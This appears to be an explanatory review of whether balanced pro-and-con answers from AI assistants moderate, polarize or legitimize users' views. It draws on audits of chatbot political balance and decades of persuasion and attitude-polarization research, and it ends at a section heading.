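# Do balanced pro and con answers from AI assistants shift users toward extreme positions?

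## What is a balanced answer, and what counts as a shift toward an extreme position?

A balanced answer gives arguments for and against something without taking a side. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer this way when a subject is contested. For example, a user who asks whether a city should close its centre to cars may get a paragraph on cleaner air and safer streets, another on lost trade and harder journeys for disabled people, and no recommendation. Developers often aim for neutrality on political subjects, and listing both sides is one way to attempt it.

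A list of pros and cons could leave readers on both sides more convinced of what they already thought, instead of moving them toward the middle, if they keep the arguments that suit them and discount the rest. When an assistant lists the benefits and drawbacks of a harmful act that nearly everyone condemns, readers may also come to see the act as something on which reasonable people differ. The opposite is possible too, because people who have already read the case for the act may be harder to persuade when someone makes it in earnest.

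Few experiments have shown readers a balanced answer from an AI assistant and then measured their attitudes. Most of the evidence comes from research on speeches, news reports, health campaigns and counselling, and its value depends on how closely the messages in those studies resemble what an assistant writes. This section therefore distinguishes the forms an answer can take and the effects it might have on a reader's opinion.

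### The forms an answer can take

Suppose a manager asks an assistant whether the office should let staff bring their dogs to work. Here are six invented replies.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided message | "Yes: dogs cheer people up and get them out for a walk at lunch." |
| Non-refutational two-sided message | "Yes, dogs cheer people up, though some colleagues have allergies." |
| Refutational two-sided message | "Yes, dogs cheer people up; some colleagues have allergies, but a dog-free floor takes care of that." |
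| Bare list | "In favour, dogs cheer people up; against, some colleagues have allergies." |
| Weighted answer | "The evidence that dogs cheer people up is thin, while the risk to colleagues with allergies is well established." |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on workplace pet rules." |

The bare list and the non-refutational message contain the same two facts, and differ only in that the message includes the word "yes". Like the bare list, the weighted answer has no "yes" or "no", but most readers could tell which way it leans because it rates the evidence on each side.

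Older studies of persuasion nearly always test a message from an advocate, such as a candidate, an advertiser or a public health office. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reviews this work and defines every message type by whether the advocate ignores, mentions or refutes the other side's arguments. A message succeeds if the audience moves toward the advocate's standpoint. A balanced answer has no standpoint, so researchers who apply this work to balanced answers need a new definition of an effect.

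Some persuasion studies do leave the conclusion out. O'Keefe reports on 17 experiments that compared messages with and without an explicit statement of the advocate's overall claim, and the explicit ones persuaded slightly better (a correlation of about 0.10). But even the messages without that statement argued for the advocate's side, so they were not close to a bare list of pros and cons.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) has a design much closer to a person getting a balanced answer from an AI assistant. Participants talked with one of three chatbots about whether economic growth can help environmental protection. One opposed whatever view the participant expressed, another supported it, and the "balanced" one did neither. The match is still only approximate, because a chatbot can avoid endorsing or opposing a person's view without setting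 out the arguments on each side.

Real answers can also be hard to classify. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts an answer as taking a position if the system offers any view of its own, including the view that both sides have real merit. Describing the sides without endorsing any of them is classified separately. Under that rule, adding a courteous closing sentence about the merits of both sides is enough to turn a list of arguments into a stance. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose four ways for a single reply to approximate neutrality: refusal, avoidance (saying something related without answering), reasonable pluralism (presenting all reasonable viewpoints) and output transparency (labelling a biased reply as non-neutral). Reasonable pluralism is the closest of the four to a balanced answer, but the word "reasonable"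 allows a developer to leave a viewpoint out, so somebody has to judge which viewpoints qualify.

An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes two AI replies about the death penalty. One model wrote that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model, instructed to stay neutral, gave strong arguments from both sides and ended with the statement that there was "no widespread consensus" and that the states still disagreed about using the death penalty. That statement is a claim about how far other people agree, and such claims can affect readers separately from the arguments.

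### How often assistants give balanced answers

In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six AI models and recorded whether each reply contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that, in the same test, Anthropic's Claude presented both sides in 57 percent of its answers and xAI's Grok in 27 percent. Grok's remaining answers were split fairly evenly between left-only and right-only arguments.

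These figures come from a test too limited to show that Gemini is especially likely to give balanced answers or that ChatGPT rarely does. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and 30 words leave little room for a second side. The newspaper also assigned the labels itself. It labelled 180 answers, 30 from each of six models, so a single answer changes a model's percentage by more than three points.

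*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, separates some of these influences. Using the Post's instructions, it found similar results for GPT-5.5 and a left-only share of 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The left-only share fell to 62 percent for GPT-5.5 and 16.7 percent for Claude without the word limit, and to 34 and 9.3 percent without any instructions. The author then dropped questions built around a fringe position, keeping those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On these, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81.1 percent of the time and Claude did so every time.

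The final step changes the questions but not the instructions, so it provides no further evidence about the effect of the prompt. AI models also did most of the scoring in the replication, and they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products were being tested. Still, one of these models matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases, which suggests that the disagreement is about the prompt and the choice of questions and has very little to do with who did the labelling.

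The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, a question that the replication treats as fringe and that bears directly on harmful acts. The Decoder notes that only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the American economy. A count of both-sides answers scores Gemini's reply as balanced and the others as slanted. Yet it is also the kind of answer that might make a harmful act more acceptable, or create a false balance when one side has much better evidence.

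Answers counted as giving "both sides" can include even lists, weighted answers, and advocacy with one opposing point. In the LessWrong replication's stricter rescoring, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21.1 percent failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive treatment. For Claude, 29.5 percent showed a leftward preference. Many answers that would be labeled balanced in a simple count therefore favor one side to some degree.

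Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used a finer scale. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they gave six models 77 kinds of writing task (speeches, policy briefs, letters, social media captions) on each of 107 policy proposals. An AI classifier sorted the texts into six types, from "only pro" through "neutral/ambivalent" to "only con", plus refusal. When the prompt did not ask for a particular side, OpenAI's model produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals, Gemini on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. Refusals made up 0.9 percent of all outputs. The neutral category is broader than the balanced answer because it includes text that is merely descriptive or unclear, and the team has not yet finished checking the classifier against human coders. Still, OpenAI's model looked the most one-sided in the Post's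 test, while its model here was the most balanced of the six. The two studies differ in language, questions, tasks, some model versions and the length allowed, and the replication shows how much length alone can change the results.

Users can also get one-sided answers by asking for them. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked models for a text arguing that a proposal was a good idea, the models complied 83 to 93 percent of the time. When asked to argue that it was a bad idea, they complied at least 97 percent of the time. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) used the most restrictive prompts, which required a yes or a no. It reports balanced replies in at most 11 percent of cases for any combination of topic, model and setting, and none in most combinations.

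Averages over many answers can also be misleading. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok's mean score was −0.459 on a scale from −2 to +2, which looks like a mild lean against. That score averaged 11 texts wholly in favour, 20 wholly against, 25 neutral ones and 18 that leaned one way or the other. Each reader gets a single text, and most of these texts took a side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This does not contradict the Post, because the figure covers all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, and lopsided coverage is only one of the forms of bias OpenAI looked for. No study here directly measures how often people who ask a contested question receive a balanced answer. The safest reading is that balanced answers are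 common when users ask an open question and leave room for a full reply, and rare when they ask for a one-line verdict.

### Four things that can happen to an opinion

Much of the research on balanced answers measures whether people like them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants each rated four AI replies on political issues. The study's standard of neutrality is based on approval from both political sides. The balanced reply met this standard on 60 percent of the issues, and the runner-up on 15 percent. These results are useful to a developer who wants to be thought fair, but a reader can approve of an answer and still keep the same opinion or come away with a stronger one.

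To see a change in opinion, researchers ask people to rate something on a scale with a neutral midpoint, before and after reading or in comparison with people who read something else. Take a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Four results are worth keeping apart:

- **Attitude extremity** is how far a person's rating lies from the midpoint, whichever side it is on.
- **Polarization** is opposed people or groups moving further apart.
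- **A shift in the average view** is a change in the mean rating, up or down.
- **Legitimation** is an act or view coming to seem more acceptable, or more widely accepted, than it did before.

An attitude's extremity is its distance from neutral, and its direction is whether it is favourable or unfavourable. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* points out that most attitude scales record both at once. On a scale from 1 to 7, scores of 5 and 7 are both favourable, but 7 is further from the neutral point at 4. To isolate extremity, a researcher can measure only the distance from neutral, so that two points below and two points above both count as 2. Extremity matters because more extreme attitudes tend to last longer, resist change better and predict behaviour more accurately.

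Six hypothetical readers start at −2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 2, so three oppose a proposal and three support it. In one scenario, each reads a balanced answer and moves one step further from zero. In another, each moves half a step toward support.

| | Ratings | Mean | Mean extremity | Gap between the two camps' means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| One step outward | −3, −2, −2, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
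| Half a step up | −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

In the outward case, the mean does not move, so comparing only average opinions would suggest that the answer had no effect, even though every reader has become more extreme and the camps have moved further apart. In the upward case, the mean rises by half a point while extremity and the gap between the camps stay the same, so the answer has persuaded people without polarizing them.

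Extremity and polarization rise together in this example because the camps sit on opposite sides of the midpoint, but polarization can also rise without extremity. Suppose two equally large groups are both mildly in favour, with everyone in the first at 1 and everyone in the second at 2. If the first group drops to 0 and the second climbs to 3, the gap between them grows from 1 to 3 while mean extremity remains 1.5. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word, including the spread between the most distant individuals, the dispersion of the whole population and the distance between group averages. They argue that for any two of these senses, one can construct a case in which the first rises while the second stays the same or falls. A claim that balanced answers "polarize" users is therefore unclear without a stated measure.

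The problem is worse with harmful acts, because opinion starts at one end of the scale. Suppose five readers rate such an act −3 and a sixth rates it −2. After reading an even-handed list of its benefits and drawbacks, each moves up one step, leaving five at −2 and one at −1. Mean extremity has fallen from 2.83 to 1.83, so by that measure the list has moderated its readers. But all six now see the act as more legitimate than before, which a measure of extremity does not capture.

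The scale also has a ceiling effect, because five of these readers were already at −3 and could not have registered a stronger objection. A study of a widely condemned act is therefore unlikely to detect a rise in extremity. If it finds a fall, that is a bad outcome unless the original condemnation was flawed.

On a scale of acceptability, legitimation appears as an ordinary shift in the mean, but people's beliefs about what others accept can change separately from their own ratings. Six readers could all keep their rating of a harmful act at −3 and still come away believing that more of their neighbours approve of it. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people through five surveys around the June 2015 US ruling. After the ruling, participants saw more public support for same-sex marriage than before, while their own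 attitudes stayed the same. In a separate experiment that presented a favourable ruling as likely, both changed. A Supreme Court judgment carries an authority that a chatbot's list of pros and cons lacks, so the study cannot show that such a list would have this effect. It does show that researchers have to ask people both what they accept and what they think others accept.

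## Do two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones?

In early 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war. It wanted radio talks that would show them how much fighting remained, but the people making such programmes disagreed about whether to mention the opposing arguments. Some thought this would raise doubts. Others thought that men who already disagreed would rehearse their own arguments while listening, and resent the speaker for leaving them out. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested both approaches for the War Department and published the results in 1949.

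### The wartime radio talks

*The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their account. In both talks, a commentator concluded that the war with Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk ran about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the strength of the army that US forces had yet to meet, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided talk contained the same material plus four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses, such as US naval victories and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator raised each of these points where it was relevant.

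The commentator acknowledged the American advantages but argued that the war would be long in spite of them, which puts the talk somewhere between a non-refutational and a refutational message. The talk was very different from a bare list of pros and cons, because the opposing side got about four of the 19 minutes and the commentator told the men what to conclude.

Soldiers from eight training companies filled in what they took to be a general survey, which asked them to guess how long the war with Japan would last. A week later, eight platoons heard the one-sided talk, eight heard the two-sided talk and eight heard neither, and the men guessed again. Both times, 625 men answered. For each talk, the researchers took the percentage of men whose guess had lengthened by at least half a year and subtracted the percentage whose guess had shortened. They then subtracted the same net figure for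 the men who had heard no talk.

| Group of soldiers | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of under two years | 36% | 48% |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| No high school diploma, expected under two years | 44% | 51% |
| No high school diploma, expected two years or more | 64% | −3% |
| High school graduates, expected under two years | 30% | 44% |
| High school graduates, expected two years or more | 39% | 54% |

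The two-sided talk was more persuasive among men who disagreed with the commentator, and the one-sided talk was more persuasive among men who already agreed with him. Men who disagreed outnumbered the others by about three to one, and the two talks were almost equally persuasive over the whole sample. Results also differed by education, with the one-sided talk leading by 46 percent to 31 percent among men who had not finished high school and the two-sided talk leading by 49 percent to 35 percent among graduates. These findings led to a rule of thumb that speakers should give both sides to educated or hostile audiences and one side to audiences that already agree with them.

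The last four rows of the table weaken the case for that rule. The two-sided talk persuaded better in three of the four groups, including graduates who already agreed. The one-sided talk's advantage among sympathetic listeners came entirely from men without a diploma who already expected a long war, and by a rough count only 25 to 30 such men heard each talk. Hovland and colleagues calculated that the chance of sampling error producing so large a gap was less than one in 100. But that calculation treats the men as independent, although whole platoons listened together, and the gap is the largest of several they examined.

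These rows also contain some early evidence about extremity. For a man who already expected a war of two years or more, a longer guess was a more extreme one. Graduates in this position moved to longer guesses more often after the two-sided talk than after the one-sided talk. Among the men without a diploma, the two-sided talk seems to have stopped this movement altogether. Both talks argued for a conclusion, though, so the graduates may have been following the commentator, and a bare list of pros and cons has no conclusion to follow.

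An omission from both talks led to an unplanned result. Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, and the men heard them less than a week after Moscow announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Tokyo. When asked what was missing, 23 percent of those who heard the two-sided talk named Russian help, compared with 13 percent of those who heard the one-sided talk. Among optimists who were counting on Russia, only 37 percent thought the two-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 percent for the one-sided talk. Among the other optimists, the two-sided talk did slightly better, 61 percent to 56 percent.

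Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover everything loses credibility by leaving out an important argument the audience already knows. They also believed that the omission made the two-sided talk less persuasive. Its lead over the one-sided talk was 7 points among optimists counting on Russia and 16 points among the rest, but with only 66 to 86 men in each group, the difference between those leads could easily be chance. The evidence on the men's ratings is stronger, and it matters for AI assistants because a reply that lists "arguments for" and "arguments against" also looks complete.

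Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe, so the talk that moved more men toward the commentator's forecast also moved more of them away from the correct answer. Studies like this measure a message's success by how many people come to agree with the speaker, whether or not the speaker is right.

### What the meta-analyses found

Later experiments gave conflicting results, which reviewers reconciled by separating two-sided messages that answer the opposing arguments (refutational) from those that only mention them (non-refutational). Allen (1991), in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, pooled the studies and found that refutational two-sided messages persuaded best, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational two-sided messages.

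Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis, covering 107 studies and 20,111 people, found the same order. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports its averages. Across 42 studies, refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, by an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, non-refutational two-sided messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages, by an average correlation of 0.05.

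Both differences are small. If people rate a proposal from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then compared with readers of the one-sided message, readers of the refutational message rate it about a quarter of a point higher (a correlation of 0.08) and readers of the non-refutational message rate it about 0.15 points lower (a correlation of −0.05).

O'Keefe also found that, in advertising, messages that raised an objection without answering it persuaded about as well as one-sided ones. On other topics, such as political and social questions, they were less persuasive than one-sided ones. One likely reason is that people expect advertisers to hide faults, so an advertiser who admits one gains some trust, which helps offset the damage. Contested questions put to an assistant are more often political, medical or moral than commercial, so the results from outside advertising are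 more relevant.

The audience's initial position seemed important in 1945 but hardly mattered in O'Keefe's review. Allen had expected it to matter, based on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in which a message's effect depends on how much thought people give it. The pooled results contradicted that prediction. The reviews are a better guide than the wartime finding, which depends heavily on one small group of soldiers.

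The order is an average, and individual experiments depart from it. *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (Okuno, Arai and colleagues, 2022) tested all three types of message on 1,184 people in Japan. The one-sided version described a vaccine's benefits. The non-refutational version added that an estimated 15 to 30 percent of recipients have side effects, and the refutational version also explained that most of these are mild and pass within days. When the vaccine was for a fictitious new disease, people who read the one-sided version were the least willing to get vaccinated, so mentioning side effects worked better than leaving them out, even without the reassurance. Most adults already know that vaccines can have side effects, which may be why mentioning them did so little harm. Everyone also read a further warning about side effects partway through,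 so the result partly reflects how well the first message helped people resist that warning, as well as how persuasive it was on its own.

In an experiment reported in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. One version gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The other acknowledged common worries first and then rebutted them. The researchers credited the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to an unspecified source. On a 7-point scale, belief that the vaccine is safe in pregnancy averaged 5.65 after the two-sided version and 5.34 after the one-sided version.

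The advantage was 0.47 of a point with the DeepSeek label and 0.15 with the health commission's label, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that an AI label cancels the benefit of answering objections. It had no baseline measurement and no group that read the false claim without a correction, so it cannot show how much either version changed people's minds. It also tested a correction with a definite conclusion, and did not test a list of pros and cons without one.

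### Why answering an objection might matter

Researchers usually say a two-sided message might help because the speaker may seem more honest and better informed, and because listeners may think of fewer counterarguments once the speaker has dealt with the obvious ones. They also say it might hurt because an unanswered objection leaves doubt, especially in people who had never thought of it. The order Allen and O'Keefe found makes sense if a refutational message gets the benefits without the doubt, while a non-refutational message gains some credibility but is hurt more by the objection it leaves unanswered.

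Allen favoured the discounting hypothesis, which holds that audiences find a message less credible when it seems to hide something. Credibility can't be the whole explanation, because a speaker who mentions an objection without refuting it hides even less than one who refutes it, yet persuades less. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* explains this loss more simply: the speaker has in effect given the audience reasons to disagree. Hovland and colleagues thought much the same about the soldiers without a diploma who already expected a long war, some of whom may never have considered the American advantages before the commentator listed them.

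How a speaker describes the other side also affects the speaker's credibility. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, had participants read exchanges between two speakers about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker either restated the first speaker's case accurately, distorted it or left it out, then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Distorting the opponent's case made the speaker seem less trustworthy and less reasonable. A two-sided message that gives a feeble version of the opposing case may therefore gain little of the credibility that fairness is supposed to bring.

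There is less evidence on these mechanisms than on the effects. In Xu and colleagues' flu vaccine experiment, people who read the rebuttal version rated its arguments as more convincing, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of its advantage. But finding an argument for a claim convincing is nearly the same as believing the claim, so the result explains little. A refutational message also tends to contain more evidence than its one-sided counterpart, because rebutting an argument usually takes evidence. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the extra evidence rather than from mentioning the other side.

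### Openness among people with strong views

People whose opinions rest on moral conviction are hard to persuade by any method. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, Xu and Petty (2021) tested whether two-sided messages work better than one-sided ones on these people. The first two studies had 375 participants in the United States and covered gun control and letting Nazis speak in high schools, according to Young's (2021) article for the British Psychological Society, *When people hold morally-based attitudes, two-sided messages can encourage them to consider*. Everyone read a message against their own position. For example, people who opposed the Nazi speakers read strong arguments for allowing them, and in the two-sided version the writer also acknowledged that some people might find this too much for high school students.

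Participants then rated how open they were to reconsidering. Among those who read the one-sided message, people with a stronger moral basis for their view were less open. This pattern disappeared among those who read the two-sided message, both on an issue that divides society fairly evenly and on one where most people agree.

Acknowledging the other side helped only when the message gave a serious version of the reader's reasons. In a follow-up study, the two-sided message gave only weak reasons, such as the complaint that guns make upsetting loud noises, and it did no better than a one-sided message. A preregistered study then tested people who did not think that everyone should always wear a mask outdoors during the Covid-19 pandemic. The two-sided message did more than the one-sided message to raise both their openness and their stated intention to wear masks more often.

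*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) extended the finding to strong attitudes on less moral topics and to attitudes based on political identity, in three studies with 963 people. Two-sided messages became more effective relative to one-sided messages as people's certainty rose. The best explanation in the data was that readers appreciated the speaker for acknowledging their view, which explained more than their general opinion of the speaker.

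A person who rates a proposal −3 can become more open to reconsidering it without changing their attitude, and still rate it −3 a year later. The intention to wear a mask comes closer to a change of mind, but participants were only saying what they planned to do, just after reading the message. The main finding is also that the difference between two-sided and one-sided messages depends on how strong the reader's attitude is, so it does not mean that two-sided messages work better on everyone.

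Greater openness is also not always desirable. If someone objects on moral grounds to Nazis addressing schoolchildren, becoming more willing to reconsider could be a first step toward legitimizing Nazism. If a respectful acknowledgement makes people more willing to listen, it does so whether the case they hear is good or bad.

### Where the opposing argument goes

The order of two opposing arguments can change their effect. In a primacy effect, the argument people read first has more influence, perhaps because it shapes how they read the other. A recency effect is the opposite, with more influence going to the last argument, which is freshest in memory when people form a judgment.

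Timing helps determine whether the side heard first or last has the advantage. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with two sides of a court case and varied the delays. The side heard last had the advantage when the two sides were a week apart and people judged right after the second. The side heard first had the advantage when people heard one side right after the other and judged a week later. Without either delay, neither side had much advantage.

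A user reads both columns of an assistant's reply within a minute or so. If the court case findings apply here, the order of the columns should make little difference to what the user thinks immediately, and any later advantage should go to the side listed first. That would often be the pros, since "pros and cons" is the usual order. The findings may not apply, because a few bullet points are very different from trial material, but a researcher could easily test this by reversing the columns for half the readers.

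When a message includes a rebuttal, its placement also matters. Readers can weigh an objection against its answer when the two appear together, but they may stop reading before they reach an answer that comes later. In the flu vaccine correction, the rebuttal came right after the worry. The army's commentator spread the opposing points through his talk, placing each next to the relevant evidence. A bare list of pros and cons groups each side separately, so readers have to work out which drawback, if any, answers which benefit.

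### How reliable these effects are

Giving both sides is a choice about message design, and O'Keefe later warned against expecting much from such choices. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 30 meta-analyses, each on one choice such as using humour, telling a story or giving both sides. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.10, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to a three-point difference on a scale built like an IQ test.

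The average difference in persuasiveness between two-sided and one-sided messages was practically zero (−0.002). This average combines refutational and non-refutational two-sided messages, so a small gain for one type and a small loss for the other cancel out.

O'Keefe and Hoeken were more concerned about the variation from study to study. For each choice, they calculated a 95 percent prediction interval, the range where the result of the next similar study will probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included results in both directions. For two-sided messages, it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. On the IQ-style scale, the next two-sided message could do eight points better or worse than its one-sided counterpart. Mixing refutational and non-refutational messages explains only a small part of that range, because their averages are only 0.13 apart.

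O'Keefe and Hoeken found little evidence that matching the design to the audience or kind of message makes it much more persuasive. Even when they picked the condition with the largest effect for each design choice, the correlation typically rose by only 0.06, and most of the intervals still included zero. They allow that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet, and many of the studies were too small to find them. The median study had 161 participants, while reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780, and detecting O'Keefe's penalty of 0.05 would take roughly four times as many.

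Nearly all of this research compares one message with another, so a small difference doesn't mean the messages are weak; both could be very effective. The wartime study is more informative here because it included men who heard no talk. Compared with them, both talks lengthened many soldiers' guesses, even though the two talks were almost equally effective overall.

### What carries over to a balanced answer

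A bare list of pros and cons leaves every argument unanswered, so the results for non-refutational messages are a better guide to its effects than the results for refutational ones. Suppose an assistant could either condemn a harmful act outright or list the act's benefits and drawbacks. For a reader who might have accepted the condemnation, the listed benefits are unanswered objections. Based on O'Keefe's average, the list should leave readers slightly less opposed to the act than the condemnation would. The difference would be about 0.15 of a point on the −3 to +3 scale if opinions vary as much as in the earlier example. Opinions vary much less when nearly everyone starts close to −3. With a standard deviation of half a point, the same correlation gives a difference of 0.05 of a point.

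That estimate assumes that removing the advocate's conclusion changes nothing else, which may well be wrong. A bare list doesn't show readers which side the writer thinks is stronger, as a non-refutational message still does. The same average also applies in the other direction, because the drawbacks in the list are unanswered objections to the case in favour. A list should therefore persuade less toward either side than a message written for that side, but this comparison does not show how readers' views change from where they began.

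The findings on openness are harder to apply to AI assistants. The readers Xu and Petty studied appreciated it when someone arguing against them acknowledged their side, but an assistant with no stated position isn't conceding anything when it lists a user's reasons. Users might still be glad to see their side described fairly, and annoyed when it is presented weakly or a major argument is missing.

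The largest gap in this research concerns polarization. Persuasion experiments report how far an audience moved, on average, toward the speaker's position, and that average can hide two groups moving further apart.

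## Does reading both sides drive people further apart?

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their view without question and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. If so, a balanced answer could leave opposed readers further apart. Their experiment is still the best-known evidence that reading both sides polarizes people. Later researchers have repeated its main results but rejected its conclusion.

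### The death penalty experiment

The three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed crime rates over time and the other compared different states. The psychologists varied which finding students read first and which method was paired with each finding.

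For each study, students first read a card with only the result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. After that, they rated how well done and how convincing the study was, explained their ratings in an essay, and rated the change in their views again.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results alongside those of their own replication. In the replication, 118 people recruited online read the same materials with updated dates and graphs.

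| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| How well done was the study that found none? | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Reported change in support after both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |

In both experiments, people showed biased assimilation, meaning they judged evidence for their own view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. In both, supporters of the death penalty also said they had come to favour it more, and opponents said they had come to oppose it more.

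A balanced answer usually resembles the result cards more than the full materials, because it states claims without describing methods or criticisms. In 1979, the students reported much less divergence after the result cards alone (0.6 for supporters and −0.5 for opponents) than after the full materials. The replication found no such difference. Its participants reported changes of about three points in each direction from the result cards alone, and nearly all of the change came from the study they agreed with.

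### What people say about their own change

Students in the 1979 experiment had to recall their earlier opinion and judge how far they had moved from it. Someone who has just written an essay criticizing the other side's study may feel more certain than before without having changed their position.

In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared these self-reports with ratings that participants gave before and after reading. Participants said they had become more extreme on capital punishment, especially those who already held extreme views, but the before-and-after ratings showed no polarization. On affirmative action, participants did not report becoming more extreme. The researchers also expected participants who reported becoming more extreme to write particularly strong essays afterwards, but these participants did not.

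Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate position to an extreme one. They distinguished this from a move from neutral to moderate, which they called "articulating a position". Both moves raise attitude extremity, but the second is hardly a sign that an AI assistant has done harm, because a user who has never thought about a subject may ask about it in order to form an opinion and end up mildly in favour.

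Kuhn and Lao also offered evidence that thinking about an issue makes people more extreme, whether or not they read anything new. If they are right, a list of pros and cons could make someone more extreme by getting them to think about the subject, and a question without an answer could do the same.

Guess and Coppock report that no replication using before-and-after ratings has found polarization. That is consistent with Kuhn and Lao's result if a few people become more extreme while the average stays the same. But before-and-after ratings can hide a real shift toward the extremes when researchers select people with strong views. Some of those people will have given an unusually strong answer on the first survey and will drift back toward the middle on the second, whatever they read in between. Researchers can correct for this with a comparison group, which should drift by the same amount.

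### Mixed evidence against a comparison group

The 1979 experiment had no comparison group, because all 48 students read both findings. Guess and Coppock added one by randomly assigning people to read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, one of each, or a pair with at least one inconclusive report. Their experiment had 686 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects the published count.

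The most direct test of polarization compares the 118 people who read one report of each kind with the 112 who read two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence drives people apart, supporters who read it should favour the death penalty more than supporters who read inconclusive reports, and opponents who read it should favour it less than their counterparts. On a 7-point scale, support was 0.19 points higher among supporters who read mixed evidence and 0.06 points higher among opponents who did, and both differences could easily be chance. Belief that the death penalty reduces crime was also higher in both groups, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 points among opponents.

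These figures rule out a large effect but not a modest one. By a rough calculation, the gap between the camps in support for the death penalty grew by 0.13 points, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of half a point. If thinking about the death penalty is enough to make attitudes more extreme, this comparison would miss that effect, because the inconclusive reports also made people think about it.

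Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment had a more neutral comparison. Its 1,169 participants watched two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage, two against, one of each, or two about mundane state wage rules. Compared with the mundane videos, watching one video from each side raised the minimum wage that participants thought right by $0.60 among opponents of an increase, $0.46 among moderates and $0.49 among supporters. Some videos mentioned specific amounts, which may have influenced these answers. On a separate question about how strongly they favoured an increase, all three groups showed slightly less support after the mixed pair, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

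One result from this experiment does point toward polarization. Opinions were more spread out among people who saw the two older presenters, one on each side, than among people who saw the mundane videos, with standard deviations of 2.09 and 1.64 on the 7-point question. Bramson and colleagues count dispersion as one of nine senses of polarization. But opinions also spread out when everybody moves in the same direction and some move further than others, so the result doesn't show that the camps moved in opposite directions. The other three mixed pairings gave weaker signs of polarization or none.

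### How biased judgments can leave the gap unchanged

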